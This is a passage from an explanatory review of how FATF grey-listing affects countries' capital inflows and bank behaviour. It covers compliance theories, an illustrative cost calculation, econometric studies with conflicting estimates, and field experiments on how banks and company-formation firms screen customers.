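A different tradition, associated with the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes, assumes that governments keep most of their international commitments. When they fail, it is usually because of unclear rules, honest disagreement, or a shortage of money and trained staff. Threats do little about any of these. If a country has only four financial investigators, a London bank closing an account won't help it bring complex money-laundering cases.

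Much of the FATF's work fits this description. Its experts explain the standards, study new laundering methods, and advise governments on their action plans. They also had to convince governments that money laundering was a serious problem, since few countries treated it as a separate crime before the late 1980s. Attitudes can shift further. In Singapore, the idea behind anti-laundering laws moved from preventing crime in the early 1990s to showing respect for international norms by the 2010s.

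Persuasion explains less convincingly why offshore centres changed their laws after 2000, since many had shown little interest in the standards until the FATF threatened to name them. But the effects of pressure and persuasion are hard to separate, because a grey-listed country gets bad publicity, a detailed plan, deadlines and regular advice all at once. If it then reforms, we can't tell from comparing its laws before and after the listing whether fear or help caused the reform.

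### The sums a bank and a government might do

A worked example shows how these forces could combine. All the numbers in it are invented.

A large European bank earns $400,000 a year from the accounts it keeps for banks in Country A, a small trading economy. After the FATF lists the country, the bank's compliance department wants two more analysts, new software and a yearly audit, which together cost $600,000 a year. These costs are the same whether A's banks send a thousand payments or a million. The bank would lose $200,000 a year, so it closes the accounts. Country B is also on the list, but the bank earns $12 million a year there, so it pays for the same checks and keeps the accounts open.

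A's ministers don't see the bank's accounts, and they put the chance that foreign banks will leave at 50%. A withdrawal would cost the economy $6 million a month, so the expected loss is $3 million a month. The ministers look five years ahead. Reform would take two years, so it would spare the country three years of expected losses, or $108 million. Investigators' salaries and the loss of some secretive customers would cost $60 million, so the ministers expect reform to leave the country $48 million better off.

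| | Country A: small and open | Country B: large | Country C: already cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that foreign banks leave | 50% | 1% | They left years ago |
| Monthly loss if they leave | $6 million | $150 million | No further loss |
| Expected loss over the 36 months that reform would save | $108 million | $54 million | $0 |
| Cost of reform | $60 million | $400 million | $60 million |
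| Does reform pay? | Yes | No | No |

Small, open economies give in first because they depend heavily on foreign payments and because the fixed cost of checks is large compared with what a bank can earn there. Country C has no foreign banking left to lose. North Korea is the closest real case, and it has stayed on the black list almost permanently. Iran is in a similar position, though it has ratified two UN conventions, which suggests it still sees some value in satisfying the FATF.

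The answer changes with the assumptions. If A's ministers care only about the three years before an election, reform spares them twelve months on the list, worth $36 million, so they do nothing. If they can finish the reforms before the FATF lists them, they avoid all sixty months and save $180 million, so the threat of being listed can give them more reason to reform than being listed does.

Drezner's powerful states would matter most in Country B. If an American threat raised the chance of withdrawal from 1% to 10%, the expected loss would reach $540 million, which would exceed the cost of reform there too. Outside help could matter more for a poor country, since a donor who covered $40 million of A's costs would leave its government only $20 million to pay. But if A earned $3 million a month from customers attracted by the listing, the expected loss would disappear. Small offshore centres'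 responses are hard to predict because these centres are the most exposed to a withdrawal by foreign banks but may also earn the most from lax rules.

### Conditions for a list to work

Some of these theories require more conditions than others. Persuasion might succeed with little more than a trusted rating and achievable reforms, while market enforcement needs nearly all the conditions listed below.

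1. **Something valuable to lose.** The country depends on a service or market abroad and has no good substitute.
2. **Private gatekeepers.** Firms control access to it, can tell which customers come from the listed country, and have their own reasons to turn them away.
3. **A trusted rating.** Those firms believe that the assessor knows more than they do and doesn't simply punish its rivals.
4. **Reforms within the state's power.** The government can afford the changes, has the staff to make them, and expects to leave the list once it does.
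5. **Backing from powerful states.** The governments that host the gatekeepers agree on the standards and punish firms that ignore the risk.

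## Statistical estimates of money lost after grey-listing

If banks and investors punish listed countries, less foreign money should arrive after a listing. Several economists have found such a drop, but their estimates vary widely. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimate that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimate a fall of 1.3–2.6% of GDP. Both estimates use quarterly GDP, so the dollar amounts are about a quarter of what the same percentages of annual GDP would be.

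Capital inflows are the money that foreigners invest in a country or lend to it, minus what they withdraw. They include foreign direct investment, which pays for assets such as factories and controlling stakes in companies; portfolio investment, which buys shares and bonds; and "other investment", which is mostly loans, deposits and trade credit. They exclude export earnings and the money that migrants send home.

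It is hard to tell how much a listing reduces inflows. The FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which investors may avoid anyway. Comparing a country with its own past removes the fixed differences between countries, but a recession or political crisis could coincide with the listing. Investors may also leave before the listing, because a bad evaluation comes out more than a year earlier.

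### Early studies with mixed results

The first studies found little or no effect, according to Kida and Paetzold's summary. Robert Kudrle's *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?* (2009) followed the banking business of 38 tax havens from 2000 to 2007 and found no systematic effect. Farias and Almeida (2014) studied 36 Latin American and Caribbean countries, seven of them listed, between 2000 and 2006. Foreign direct investment in the listed countries was lower by 0.3–0.4% of GDP, a statistically significant but small reduction.

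Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2016) studied a larger sample of countries, 126 in total and 29 of them listed, from 2000 to 2015. They found no consistent effect on total bank flows, but outflows rose by about 23% a year while a country was on the list. Inflows did not change measurably.

The studies by Kudrle and by Farias and Almeida cover the old list of non-cooperative countries and end before American regulators began imposing very large fines on banks for financial-crime violations. Those fines peaked at about $15 billion in 2014, including $8.9 billion for the French bank BNP Paribas. If banks drop listed countries because they fear their own regulators, a listing in 2001 should have hurt less than one in 2014. Annual figures would also barely show a sharp fall that reversed after three months.

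### Payments to listed countries

*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used much more detailed data from SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions. The data were monthly counts, from January 2004 to August 2014, of the messages that tell a foreign bank to credit a customer's account. A Kenyan company that buys computer parts from California would generate one such message, or several if the payment passed through banks in other countries.

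One study compared the number of payments for each country each month with that country's usual level, after allowing for worldwide changes in each month and the country's own long-term trend. Grey-listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments from the rest of the world. The number they sent did not change consistently.

A general loss of correspondent accounts should reduce payments in both directions, so the fall in only one direction suggests that foreign banks were refusing particular kinds of payment. The strength of the FATF's warning also made little difference. During those years the FATF had two categories below countermeasures, and payments fell by about 8% for countries in the milder category and 11% for those in the stricter one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Iran and North Korea, the only countries facing countermeasures, received roughly 40% fewer payments,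 but both were also under international sanctions.

One prediction that Collin and colleagues registered in advance failed. They expected payments to fall most from strictly regulated countries, where banks have the most to fear from their supervisors. Payments from the United States and from FATF members as a group did not fall. The reduction came mainly from countries with weaker controls, perhaps because their banks could not check customers cheaply and gave up the business. Payments did fall from countries whose large banks also had branches in the United States, which fits the idea that American regulators influence banks abroad. The results only partly support the theory that fear of regulators drives banks away.

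The data cover the number of payments, not their value, so the 7–10% figure cannot be converted into dollars. The researchers also found weak evidence of lower exports and no statistically significant change in remittances.

### Separating the listing from everything else

Kida and Paetzold tried to measure the lost investment and lending using quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 89 countries, mostly emerging and developing economies. Missing data reduced their main regression to 81 countries, 28 of which the FATF had listed. In a simple before-and-after comparison, inflows were more than six percentage points of GDP below normal at the time of listing.

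Estimating the effect of the listing required controlling for other things that move capital around the world, such as American interest rates, commodity prices, exchange rates and credit ratings. Each measure could matter in several forms, including its level, its square and its recent change, and its effect could differ between countries. This gave 2,842 possible controls. An ordinary regression works badly with so many, and researchers who pick a few by hand may pick the ones that produce a striking result.

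They used a machine-learning method called lasso to choose. Lasso gives each control a coefficient, *β*, and looks for the set of coefficients that makes this sum as small as possible:

average of (actual value − predicted value)² + *λ*(|*β*₁| + |*β*₂| + …)

The first part grows as the predictions get worse. The second part grows with the size of the coefficients, and *λ* sets how much weight it gets. If a control doesn't improve the predictions enough to offset what its coefficient adds to the second part, the method sets that coefficient to zero, which removes the control.

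Lasso on its own is designed for prediction and can give misleading answers about causes. Kida and Paetzold therefore used a version called double selection, which has three steps:

1. Use lasso to find the controls that best predict capital inflows, ignoring the grey list.
2. Use lasso again to find the controls that best predict when a country is on the grey list.
3. Run an ordinary regression of inflows on grey-listing, including every control chosen in either step.

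Suppose that countries with shrinking currency reserves are much more likely to be listed, and that shrinking reserves also reduce inflows slightly. The first step might discard reserves as unimportant, and the estimated effect of listing would then include the drop in inflows caused by the loss of reserves. The second step prevents this error by putting reserves back into the regression.

Total inflows fell by an estimated 7.6% of quarterly GDP after grey-listing, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. Direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, portfolio investment by 2.9% and other investment by 3.6%. These add up to more than the total because each figure comes from a separate regression. Within other investment, private flows fell by 3.8% and lending by governments and official bodies fell by 0.9%.

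Kida and Paetzold acknowledge that 7.6% seems large. During the global financial crisis, only about a quarter of the quarterly falls in emerging and developing economies were larger. It would be surprising if grey-listing had the effect of a fairly serious financial crisis, since the FATF asks other countries to do almost nothing in response.

One reason to doubt the estimate is that grey-listing accounts for only about 0.7% of the observations, so a few unusual countries could strongly influence the result. Kida and Paetzold tried to correct this imbalance by removing some of the other observations, creating artificial ones that resembled the listed countries, and doing both. The estimates stayed between 6.3% and 7.5%, which shows that the imbalance itself was not distorting the calculation. But the artificial observations were modeled on the same 28 listed countries, so they add no information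 about how grey-listing would affect other countries.

The regression also lags its domestic controls by a year, so they may miss a crisis that began a few months before the listing. For example, FATF grey-listed Greece in February 2010, when investors were already alarmed about its government debt.

Lagarda and Verastegui applied the same three steps to a longer period, 2000 to 2024. They describe a sample of 86 countries, 45 of them listed, and found that capital inflows fell by 2.6% of quarterly GDP after listing. They also found a 2.1% fall in "banking inflows", the value of customer payments arriving through an interbank messaging system, using data from 2010 to 2017. A foreign investor's payment can appear in both measures, so the two losses shouldn't be added together.

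The 2.6% figure may not be reliable. When Lagarda and Verastegui controlled only for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide changes in each quarter, they estimated a 0.4% fall in capital inflows, too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate grew as they added controls, but the sample also shrank from 12,846 observations to 847 because many countries lack data on some of the controls. The larger estimate could come from better controls or from a different group of countries.

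A second method partly answers this objection. Lagarda and Verastegui used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to predict both a country's inflows and whether it was around its listing date. They then tested whether inflows were lower than predicted when a listing was not predicted. In the larger samples, they estimated that capital inflows fell by 2.3% and banking inflows by 1.8%. The size of those samples remains unexplained, because the 86 countries the paper describes can supply at most 8,600 quarterly observations over 25 years. The regressions with 12,846 must include more countries or count some of them differently.

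### Before and after the list comes out

The estimates so far are averages over several quarters on either side of a listing. Kida and Paetzold's main figure covers the quarter of the listing and three quarters on each side. The fall was 4.8% with one quarter on each side, 5.8% with two and 8.2% with four.

They suggest that some investors leave early and others take time to react, so a short window misses part of the effect. A long window also includes more unrelated events. This second explanation deserves some weight, because their own graphs show inflows dropping at the listing and then recovering. If the listing were the main cause, including more quarters before and after it should have reduced the average.

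Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the reaction to publication from whatever came before it. Their method, regression discontinuity in time, looks for a sudden break in the quarter when the FATF publishes its decision. In simplified form, the equation is:

inflows = *a* + *bt* + *τD* + *cDt*

Here *t* is the number of quarters since the listing, negative before it. *D* is 0 before the listing and 1 from then on. The equation fits one straight line to the quarters before the listing and another to those after, and *τ* is the gap between the two lines at the moment of listing. Quarters closer to the listing get more weight, and those more than four quarters away get none.

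Suppose, with invented numbers, that inflows fall by 0.1 points each quarter in the year before a listing, from 8.4% of GDP to 8.1%. If that trend continued, they would be 8.0% in the next quarter. If the line fitted after the listing starts at 6.6% instead, *τ* is −1.4 points. The method treats the earlier decline as part of the trend, so it does not count investors who left gradually because they expected the listing.

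Lagarda and Verastegui found that capital inflows fell by 1.4 percentage points of quarterly GDP at the listing date and banking inflows by 1.2 or 1.3 points. When they used the date of the first public announcement instead, both drops were slightly larger, at about 1.6 points. They conclude that some investors and banks react early but that publication also has its own effect.

Lagarda and Verastegui attribute this to software that many banks use to assign each country a risk rating, which is updated when the FATF publishes its list. A payment that used to go through automatically then waits for staff to check it. This is plausible, but they did not observe what happened inside any bank.

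The researchers ran several tests to check whether the drops could be due to chance. In one, they gave each country a false listing date taken from another FATF meeting, and repeated this 500 times. The false dates produced jumps close to zero, and the real drops lay outside the middle 99% of the results. Market volatility, oil prices, US bond yields and the value of the dollar did not jump at the real listing dates. Changing the number of quarters in the comparison barely changed the estimates. When the researchers excluded countries listed more than once, capital inflows still dropped by 1.3 points and banking inflows by 1.0.

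These tests make it unlikely that the FATF's calendar or some worldwide event explains the result. They do less to rule out bad news from the listed country. For example, a government in political trouble might miss its FATF deadlines and scare off investors in the same quarter. The estimates also rest on only 34 usable listing dates for capital inflows and 14 for banking inflows.

Collin and colleagues found a slower reaction, with no clear fall in the number of payments received until a country had been on the list for a year or more. Banks might reject a few large payments immediately and close smaller accounts later, which would reduce the value of payments before their number. Nobody has tested this explanation. The disagreement over timing matters to a government deciding how urgently to act.

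### Which countries lose most

Lagarda and Verastegui repeated their random-forest estimates for different groups of countries. Emerging and developing economies lost about twice as much, relative to GDP, as advanced ones.

| Group of countries | Change in banking inflows (% of quarterly GDP) | Change in capital inflows (% of quarterly GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging and developing | −2.1 | −2.5 |
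| Advanced | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| More open to trade | −2.1 | −2.6 |
| Less open to trade | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| More open to foreign capital | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| Less open to foreign capital | −1.4 | −1.9 |

For advanced economies, neither figure differs significantly from zero at the 5% level. The FATF has listed few of them, so this could mean that they lose nothing or that there are too few cases to tell.

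The results fit the expectation that a list has more power over countries that depend on foreign payments and have few alternatives. But even the less open countries had clear losses, and the gaps between the more and less open groups are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate. Lagarda and Verastegui measured openness by trade and by legal restrictions on capital. Neither directly measures how many foreign banks a country relies on, which is what the theory of market enforcement is about.

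### Recovery after delisting

Lagarda and Verastegui also looked for a break when a country left the list. Capital inflows rose by about 0.9 percentage points of quarterly GDP and banking inflows by about 0.8. Across their estimates, the rise offset 40–70% of the drop at listing. They attribute the shortfall to the cost of rebuilding banking relationships. A bank that has closed an account needs a reason to reopen it and must check the customer again from the beginning.

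In the same data, the number of foreign counterparties sending payments into a country fell after a listing and stayed below its earlier level for several quarters. It recovered gradually around the time of delisting.

The estimated rebound in banking inflows, 0.76 points, is uncertain. The paper reports the estimate's standard error, a measure of the likely sampling error, as 0.65 in one place and 0.45 in another. With the larger value, the increase could easily be chance. The rebound in capital inflows is clearer.

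The 40–70% figure also doesn't measure how much of the lost money ever comes back. Delisting is rarely a surprise, because the FATF announces its initial determination at least one plenary earlier. The method would count banks and investors who return between that announcement and delisting as part of the earlier trend. Others might return years later, outside the period it examines. Kida and Paetzold's graphs suggest that inflows recover within a year of listing, when many countries would still have been on the list.

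A slow recovery would make the threat of listing more serious, because the damage would outlast the listing. But it would also give ministers in a listed country less reason to hurry, since completing the action plan would bring back only part of what the country lost.

### What the estimates mean in dollars

Consider a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, or $25 billion a quarter.

| Estimate | Percentage of quarterly GDP | Dollars per quarter |
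|---|---|---|
| Kida and Paetzold, fall in capital inflows | 7.6 | $1.9 billion |
| Their 95% confidence interval | 4.6–10.5 | $1.1–2.6 billion |
| Lagarda and Verastegui, range for capital and banking inflows | 1.3–2.6 | $325–650 million |
| Their drop at the listing date | 1.2–1.4 | $300–350 million |
| Their rise at the delisting date | 0.8–0.9 | $190–215 million |

If inflows stayed $1.9 billion below normal in all seven quarters of Kida and Paetzold's main window, the country would lose about $13 billion, or 13% of a year's GDP. Farias and Almeida estimate a much smaller fall in direct investment, 0.3–0.4% of GDP. For the same country, that would be $75–100 million a quarter, about a tenth of what Kida and Paetzold's estimate for direct investment implies.

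Lagarda and Verastegui also estimate, using their two machine-learning methods, that capital inflows fell by 0.5–0.6% of annual GDP. This figure is easy to misread because it averages all years in the sample for countries that were ever listed, including years when they were not on the list. Only about 23% of those countries' combined GDP came from quarters when they were listed. A country that was listed for a full year and lost 2.3% of each quarter's GDP would lose 2.3% of its annual GDP, or $2.3 billion if its annual GDP were $100 billion.

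These sums are falls in capital inflows, not losses of income. If a foreign company postpones a $300 million factory, the country's inflows fall by $300 million, but its GDP falls only by the work and output the factory would have brought. Some of the investment may arrive later. The danger is greatest for a country that needs steady inflows to pay for imports and repay its debts. Kida and Paetzold warn that a sudden fall in inflows could lead such a country to ask the IMF for a loan.

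Outflows also matter, because a country can make up for missing foreign money if its residents send less abroad. Kida and Paetzold found that outflows surged a few quarters before the listing and then fell by about three percentage points of GDP, offsetting part of the lost inflows. Lagarda and Verastegui found instead that capital outflows rose by 1.8%, which would make the shortage worse, but their results for outflows were less stable than those for inflows.

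### Why the newer estimates are smaller

Lagarda and Verastegui do not explain why their figures are so far below those in Kida and Paetzold's IMF paper, but their results show that the mix of countries cannot account for much of the gap. Kida and Paetzold studied mostly emerging and developing economies. When Lagarda and Verastegui looked only at such economies, they found that capital inflows fell by 2.5%, still a third of the earlier estimate.

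Anticipation cannot explain much of it either. The drop of 1.4 points at the listing date does not count investors who left early, but the estimates of 2.3% and 2.6% include the quarters before the listing, as the IMF estimate does.

A more likely reason is that the two studies handled worldwide shocks differently. Kida and Paetzold allowed for differences between years and used measures such as market volatility to capture changes within a year. Lagarda and Verastegui removed the effect of anything that affected all countries in the same quarter, whether or not they had a measure of it. The difference matters because the FATF listed a large group of countries in 2010 and 2011, when capital flows were still unsettled after the financial crisis. If inflows fell everywhere in a quarter when many countries were listed, Kida and Paetzold's estimate of the effect of listing could include some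 of that fall.

The newer study also includes many listings after 2017, so the group from 2010 and 2011 affects the average less. Investors may have become less alarmed as grey-listing grew familiar, though neither study tests that.

For these reasons, 7.6% is probably too high. The drop of 1.2–1.4% at the listing date has the strongest support because it held up in the most tests. However, it measures only the immediate reaction and is based on a few dozen listings. Such estimates also depend heavily on which countries are included and what counts as a listing, as the dispute over Morse's estimate shows.

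### Legal and illegal money

The statistics in both studies record payments or investments that cross a border, but not whether the money was clean. A fall in inflows after a listing could mean that launderers had gone elsewhere, as the FATF wants, or that foreign banks had stopped financing legitimate businesses such as food importers.

Lagarda and Verastegui argue that lawful business must bear part of the loss, because the flows they studied are the main channels for ordinary trade and investment. They cannot estimate how large that part is.

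Some of the missing money may still be arriving by other routes, such as informal transfer systems or cryptocurrencies. Kida and Paetzold looked for signs of this in "net errors and omissions", the item that balances a country's international accounts by making up for unrecorded transactions. It rose slightly at the time of listing, so some money had probably moved to informal channels, but the increase was much too small to explain the whole fall. Their data end in 2017, when cryptocurrencies were less widely used than they are now. If launderers switch to these channels more readily than honest companies do, a listing could reduce recorded inflows and leave the authorities with less information about the money they most want to trace.

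*No Country for Dirty Money?*, by Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, gives some indirect evidence on what kind of business disappears. It uses differences in the timing of countries' FATF evaluations to estimate the effect of stronger anti-laundering policies. Bilateral trade fell by 4%, mainly in the kinds of goods that launderers use to disguise payments, while foreign direct investment rose by 8%. Evaluation is different from listing, but if stronger rules attract investors in the long run, a listed country that reforms could eventually gain more investment than it lost. The studies of grey-listing would miss most of that gain because they look at the months around a listing or delisting.

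## Studies that find no financial loss, and how banks use the lists

Some researchers find no sign that listing makes a country lose foreign money. They mainly dispute an estimate by Julia Morse. Her theory of market enforcement is that banks punish listed countries without orders from any state. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse found that listing reduced a country's cross-border bank liabilities, and her figures imply a fall of 14–15%. These liabilities are mostly deposits and debt securities, so a fall would suggest that foreign banks and investors had withdrawn money.

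Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, reran Morse's analysis, in which missing data had cut the sample from 47 listed countries to 10. When they put the other 37 back, the financial loss almost disappeared.

### How missing data changed the result

Morse used quarterly banking data from 2010 to 2015. Her regression compared each country's liabilities when it was listed and when it was not, controlling for a time trend and seven economic conditions, such as inflation, growth and debt. The coefficient on listing was −0.157. Because the regression used the logarithm of liabilities, this corresponds to a change of *e*^(−0.157) − 1, or −14.5%. White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*, a law firm's summary of the research, gives about 16%, roughly what you get by reading the coefficient directly as a percentage.

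Either figure is large. Between 2007 and 2009, during the global financial crisis, the median country's bank liabilities fell by about 10%.

The regression included a country's data for a quarter only if every control variable had a value. If a country published inflation and growth figures for a quarter but no debt figure, the software dropped that quarter. This removed about four-fifths of the data, leaving 656 of 3,288 observations.

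Dropping quarters can make a regression show a loss that didn't occur. Suppose a country's liabilities were $8 billion, $12 billion, $8 billion and $12 billion in the four quarters before listing, and the same in the four quarters after (these numbers are invented). The average is $10 billion in both periods. But if the two low quarters before listing and the two high quarters after it are dropped because their debt figures are missing, the regression will show a fall from $12 billion to $8 billion.

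Something like this may have happened in Morse's data. Case-Ruchala and Nance found that the missing observations for listed countries tended to be those with higher liabilities. For some of the ten countries, all the remaining quarters were ones when the country was on a list, so the regression had no unlisted quarters from that country to compare them with.

They then tested whether the controls or the sample produced the result. The last row of the table comes from the version they published in 2024.

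| Regression | Listed countries | Observations | Coefficient on listing | Approximate change in liabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morse's model | 10 | 656 | −0.157 | −14.5% |
| Same observations, no controls | 10 | 656 | −0.148 | −13.8% |
| All available observations, no controls | 47 | 2,680 | −0.029 | −2.9%, not significant |
| Missing controls filled in by estimation | 37 | 2,500 | +0.047 | +4.8%, not significant |

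Removing the controls barely changed the estimate, but adding the missing countries and quarters cut it by four-fifths. The estimate therefore depends much more on the sample than on the controls, at least among the countries for which Morse had complete data.

The ten countries may still have lost money while the other 37 did not, in which case Morse's mistake was to generalise from them. The regression on all 47 countries has no economic controls, so if banking was growing unusually fast in listed countries for other reasons, that growth could hide a loss.

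The last regression estimates the missing controls from the data that do exist. Even so, Case-Ruchala and Nance had to leave out ten listed countries, including Greece, Laos and Syria, because too little information was available. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a conference paper on 173 countries, also excluded those with the sparsest data and interpolated some of the missing values for the rest. Filling gaps keeps more countries in the analysis, but the result then depends partly on guesses about the countries with the worst statistics.

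### Correcting for different listing dates

Morse's method had a second problem, which affects many studies of policies that begin at different times in different places. An ordinary regression in such a study partly compares newly listed countries with countries that have been on the list for years. The older group is a poor benchmark if listing is still affecting it.

Suppose the FATF lists Country A in 2011, and A's liabilities then shrink by 5% a year. It lists Country B in 2013, and B's liabilities also shrink by 5% in the first year. Listing seems harmless if B is compared with A in 2013, because both lost 5% that year. The 5% loss shows up when B is compared with a country that the FATF never listed and whose liabilities stayed flat.

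In their 2024 article, Case-Ruchala and Nance used a newer method, by the econometricians Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna, that avoids the bad comparison. It groups countries by the date of their listing and calculates, for each group:

effect = (change since just before listing in the listed group) − (change over the same period in never-listed countries)

It then averages the effects across groups. The error this method corrects can hide a real loss as easily as produce a false one, so the correction could have strengthened Morse's case.

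The new analysis covered listings from 2010 to 2020 and added ten earlier years of data. It also tested for losses outside banking, in portfolio investment, foreign direct investment and World Bank aid.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of listing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bank liabilities, quarterly data | −0.10 | −0.43 to 0.23 |
| Bank liabilities, yearly data | 0.13 | −0.21 to 0.47 |
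| Portfolio inflows | 0.06 | −0.55 to 0.68 |
| Portfolio outflows | 0.23 | −0.87 to 1.33 |
| Foreign direct investment | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.09 |
| World Bank aid | 0.15 | −0.08 to 0.38 |

None of the effects differs significantly from zero under the newer method. Simpler regressions had found two significant effects. World Bank aid fell after listing, but only when the researchers filled in missing data. Portfolio outflows also fell, which would mean that money was staying in listed countries.

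But the intervals are wide. For quarterly bank liabilities, the interval runs from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%, which easily includes Morse's 14.5%. The quarterly and yearly estimates have opposite signs. Few countries joined the list on any one date, so each group is small. The method also treats a country as listed forever after the FATF first lists it, although most leave after a few years. Case-Ruchala and Nance acknowledge that the groups are small and do not claim that listing has no effect. They conclude that the evidence does not support a widespread, systematic loss.

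The simpler regression on all 47 countries is more informative about large losses. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 1%. If its assumptions are sound, it rules out a fall of 14% but is consistent with a fall of 3% or 4%.

### How banks rate a country

To find out why the money might stay, Case-Ruchala and Nance interviewed people who help banks decide which customers to accept. They conducted six interviews of about 90 minutes by video and one in person. The interviewees described the FATF's lists as a small part of the information banks use.

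Banks have many lists to consult. One interviewee named those of the US Treasury's sanctions office, the European Union, the Bank of England and the United Nations, and said there were others. A senior compliance officer told researchers studying British and Indian banks that the titles filled 35 pages, at twelve to a page, or about 420 lists. These lists serve different purposes and often disagree. Some name people under sanctions, while others rank every country for corruption or human rights.

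Many banks buy this information from specialist companies. One company scores each country by combining the FATF's findings with those of the United Nations, the World Bank, the US State Department and the anti-corruption group Transparency International. Employees in the industry said their formulas did not give the FATF's lists especially heavy weight.

A small weight can still matter if a bank treats customers differently above a certain score. Suppose a bank rates countries from 0 to 100 and checks payments manually when the score exceeds 60. Being on the grey list adds 10 points. A country that scored 55 before listing now scores 65, and its payments slow down. Nothing changes for a country that rises from 30 to 40, because it is still below the threshold, or for one that rises from 80 to 90, because the bank was already checking its payments. The average effect across all three could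 be small even though payments slowed for one of them.

This may reconcile the interviews with Lagarda and Verastegui's explanation for the sudden drop in inflows they found at listing. They attribute the drop to banks' software, which updates its country ratings when the FATF publishes its decision. No study has shown how many listed countries cross such a threshold.

Specialist companies also sell information about individual customers. One database, updated daily, contains more than five million profiles of people and companies. During an interview, one provider used its software to trace the business links between Yahya Jammeh, the exiled former ruler of the Gambia, and a house in Maryland. A bank that can do this has less reason to treat everyone from the same country alike. A country rating would matter more for customers with little information available about them, such as a small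 importer with no record abroad.

Case-Ruchala and Nance also point to a standard questionnaire from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of thirteen global banks. Banks use it to assess other banks for which they might hold accounts. Nine of its 107 questions mention the FATF, but none mentions the lists. This is weak evidence that banks ignore the lists, because a bank already knows which country the other bank is in and can look up that country's status itself.

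Banks keep the FATF's lists in their systems partly to satisfy regulators. Interviewees told Case-Ruchala and Nance that they had to show regulators that their screening software included the lists, but the two researchers doubt that regulators check how much weight banks give them. In a notice of October 2024, reported in the ABA Banking Journal (2024), the US Treasury told banks to consider the FATF's position but did not specify how much it should count.

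The interviews are useful because banks reveal little about these decisions, but there were only seven. Several interviewees worked for companies that sell detailed customer data and so have a commercial interest in describing a free list of countries as crude. A better test would be to have customers from different countries approach banks and compare the responses.

### Suspicious customers in field experiments

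Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman have run two large experiments of this kind, one on firms that set up companies and the other mainly on banks. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024) cite the first as evidence about banks, but those firms face much lighter regulation than banks and risk much less by accepting a bad customer.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) dates the first experiment to 2011–12. The researchers invented 21 customers and sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 180 countries, according to Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*. Each customer wanted a shell company (one with no real business of its own) and wanted to keep the owner's identity secret. FATF standards require firms that provide shell companies to identify the owner.

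Nearly half of the replies (48%) included no request for proper identification, and 22% included no request for any identity documents. The researchers varied the customer's background and the wording at random to compare the responses. The baseline customer came from a rich country with little corruption. In some emails, similar customers mentioned that the FATF required identification. In other emails, supposed citizens of countries associated with terrorism said they worked for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia.

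| Response from firms outside the United States | Baseline customer | Email mentions the FATF | Terrorism risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 44.9% | 48.6% | 58.1% |
| Refusal | 11.1% | 9.2% | 10.1% |
| Offer with full identity checks | 18.9% | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| Offer with partial checks | 16.5% | 16.4% | 11.1% |
| Offer with no identity checks | 8.7% | 9.0% | 5.4% |

Mentioning the FATF made almost no difference. The email did not say that the customer's country was on an FATF list, so this result is evidence about knowledge of the FATF's rules, not about its lists. The terrorism profile did make a difference, mainly because more firms ignored it.

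An anonymous company was about three times as hard to obtain from firms in tax havens as from firms in rich countries. Many havens had been targets of the FATF's first list in 2000, so pressure on governments may have changed how firms there behaved, even if the firms gave little thought to where their customers came from. The experiment can't show whether the list caused the difference.

The second experiment bears more directly on market enforcement. In *Behavioral Institutionalism*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) legally set up real companies instead of using fictitious customers. They placed companies in Australia and New Zealand as a low-risk comparison, and others in Britain, the United States and two offshore centres, the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles. Companies in Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh represented a high risk of corruption. To represent a risk of terrorist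 financing, they formed a trust in Pakistan and also tried to form a company there.

They then emailed about 5,000 banks three times each, at least three months apart, asking to open an account. They received 3,532 replies to 15,563 approaches (22.7%). They had expected a rate close to this because about 75% of the banks had ignored an innocuous test email. They also wrote to about 7,000 firms that help customers open accounts.

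The researchers asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results. The scholars expected banks to respond strongly to risk, but most differences were small. Banks ignored companies from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh somewhat more often than those from Australia and New Zealand, but otherwise treated them much the same. They treated a company that reported $30 million of business no better than one that reported $500,000. About a third of the banks and other firms that asked for identity documents did not specify that the documents had to belong to the real owner.

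Pakistan was the main exception. Banks refused or did not reply to its applicants more often, as they did with applicants from any country who insisted on secrecy. But the banks still willing to deal with these applicants did not check them more heavily. Banks seemed to choose only between accepting and rejecting a customer.

Findley and his co-authors attribute this to organisational scripts, the standard routines that large institutions use for repeated tasks. An employee who opens accounts follows a checklist and has little room to weigh one customer's risk against another's. Their published paper, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), reports that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk customers.

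These findings suggest a crude form of market enforcement, in which a bank avoids a few countries entirely and does nothing about most others, rather than carefully adjusting its behaviour to each country's risk. Pakistan was on the grey list when the researchers wrote their 2021 draft, but it also had a long association with terrorist groups, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the list contributed to the refusals. The experiment also tested how banks respond to emails from new business customers, and a bank may think harder before renewing a correspondent account through which a whole country's payments pass.

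### Belief in a penalty

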